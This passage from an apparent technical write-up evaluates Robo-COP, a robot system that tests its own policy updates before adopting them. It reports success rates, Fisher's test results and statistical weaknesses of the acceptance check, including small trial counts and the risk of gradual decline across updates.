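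| Task | Decision about the update | Successes without updates | Successes with Robo-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a pot's lid and contents | Adopted | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Moving a cup and tape | Rejected | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Putting away mustard and carrots | Never trained | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

On the first task, success doubled from 35% to 70%, but the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide (15% to 59% and 46% to 88%). Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Each task also had only one learning run, so the result can't show how often another run would produce a useful update.

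The rejected update shows why testing is worthwhile. The robot went back to the old policy and did as well as the system without updates. When the researchers separately forced an update on the third task and used it without testing, success fell to 20%.

Ten attempts are too few to catch such failures reliably. If the old policy succeeds 40% of the time, the new one needs at least three successes in ten to pass the overall check. An update that halved the success rate to 20% would still pass 32% of the time, and one that left the rate unchanged would fail 17% of the time. The reviews of individual skills have to catch the remaining bad updates, but the AI judges used in those reviews can also make mistakes.

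The simulations were larger, with 50 final tests on each of ten tasks. Robo-COP averaged 73.8%, compared with 64.8% without policy updates and 65.8% when the system retrained on a fixed schedule and adopted every update. Robo-COP rejected five of its 12 updates.

Results varied widely around the average. Robo-COP adopted updates on six tasks, and on three of them it finished below the system without updates. Much of the average gain on those six tasks came from sorting blocks, where the system without updates succeeded only 6% of the time. On the other five, the average gain was 2.8 points. On another task, Robo-COP rejected every update and still finished 30 points ahead, so differences in the systems' stored notes or chance events during learning can greatly affect results even when the policy doesn't change.

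The ten-point allowance could also let performance decline over successive updates. Robo-COP compares each update with the policy it would replace, so three updates could in principle lower overall success from 60% to 50%, then 40%, then 30%, and each would pass that check. Comparing every update with the original policy as well would catch this decline.

Neither comparison would detect a change in what people want, so someone would have to rewrite the success criterion before the robot tested its next update.
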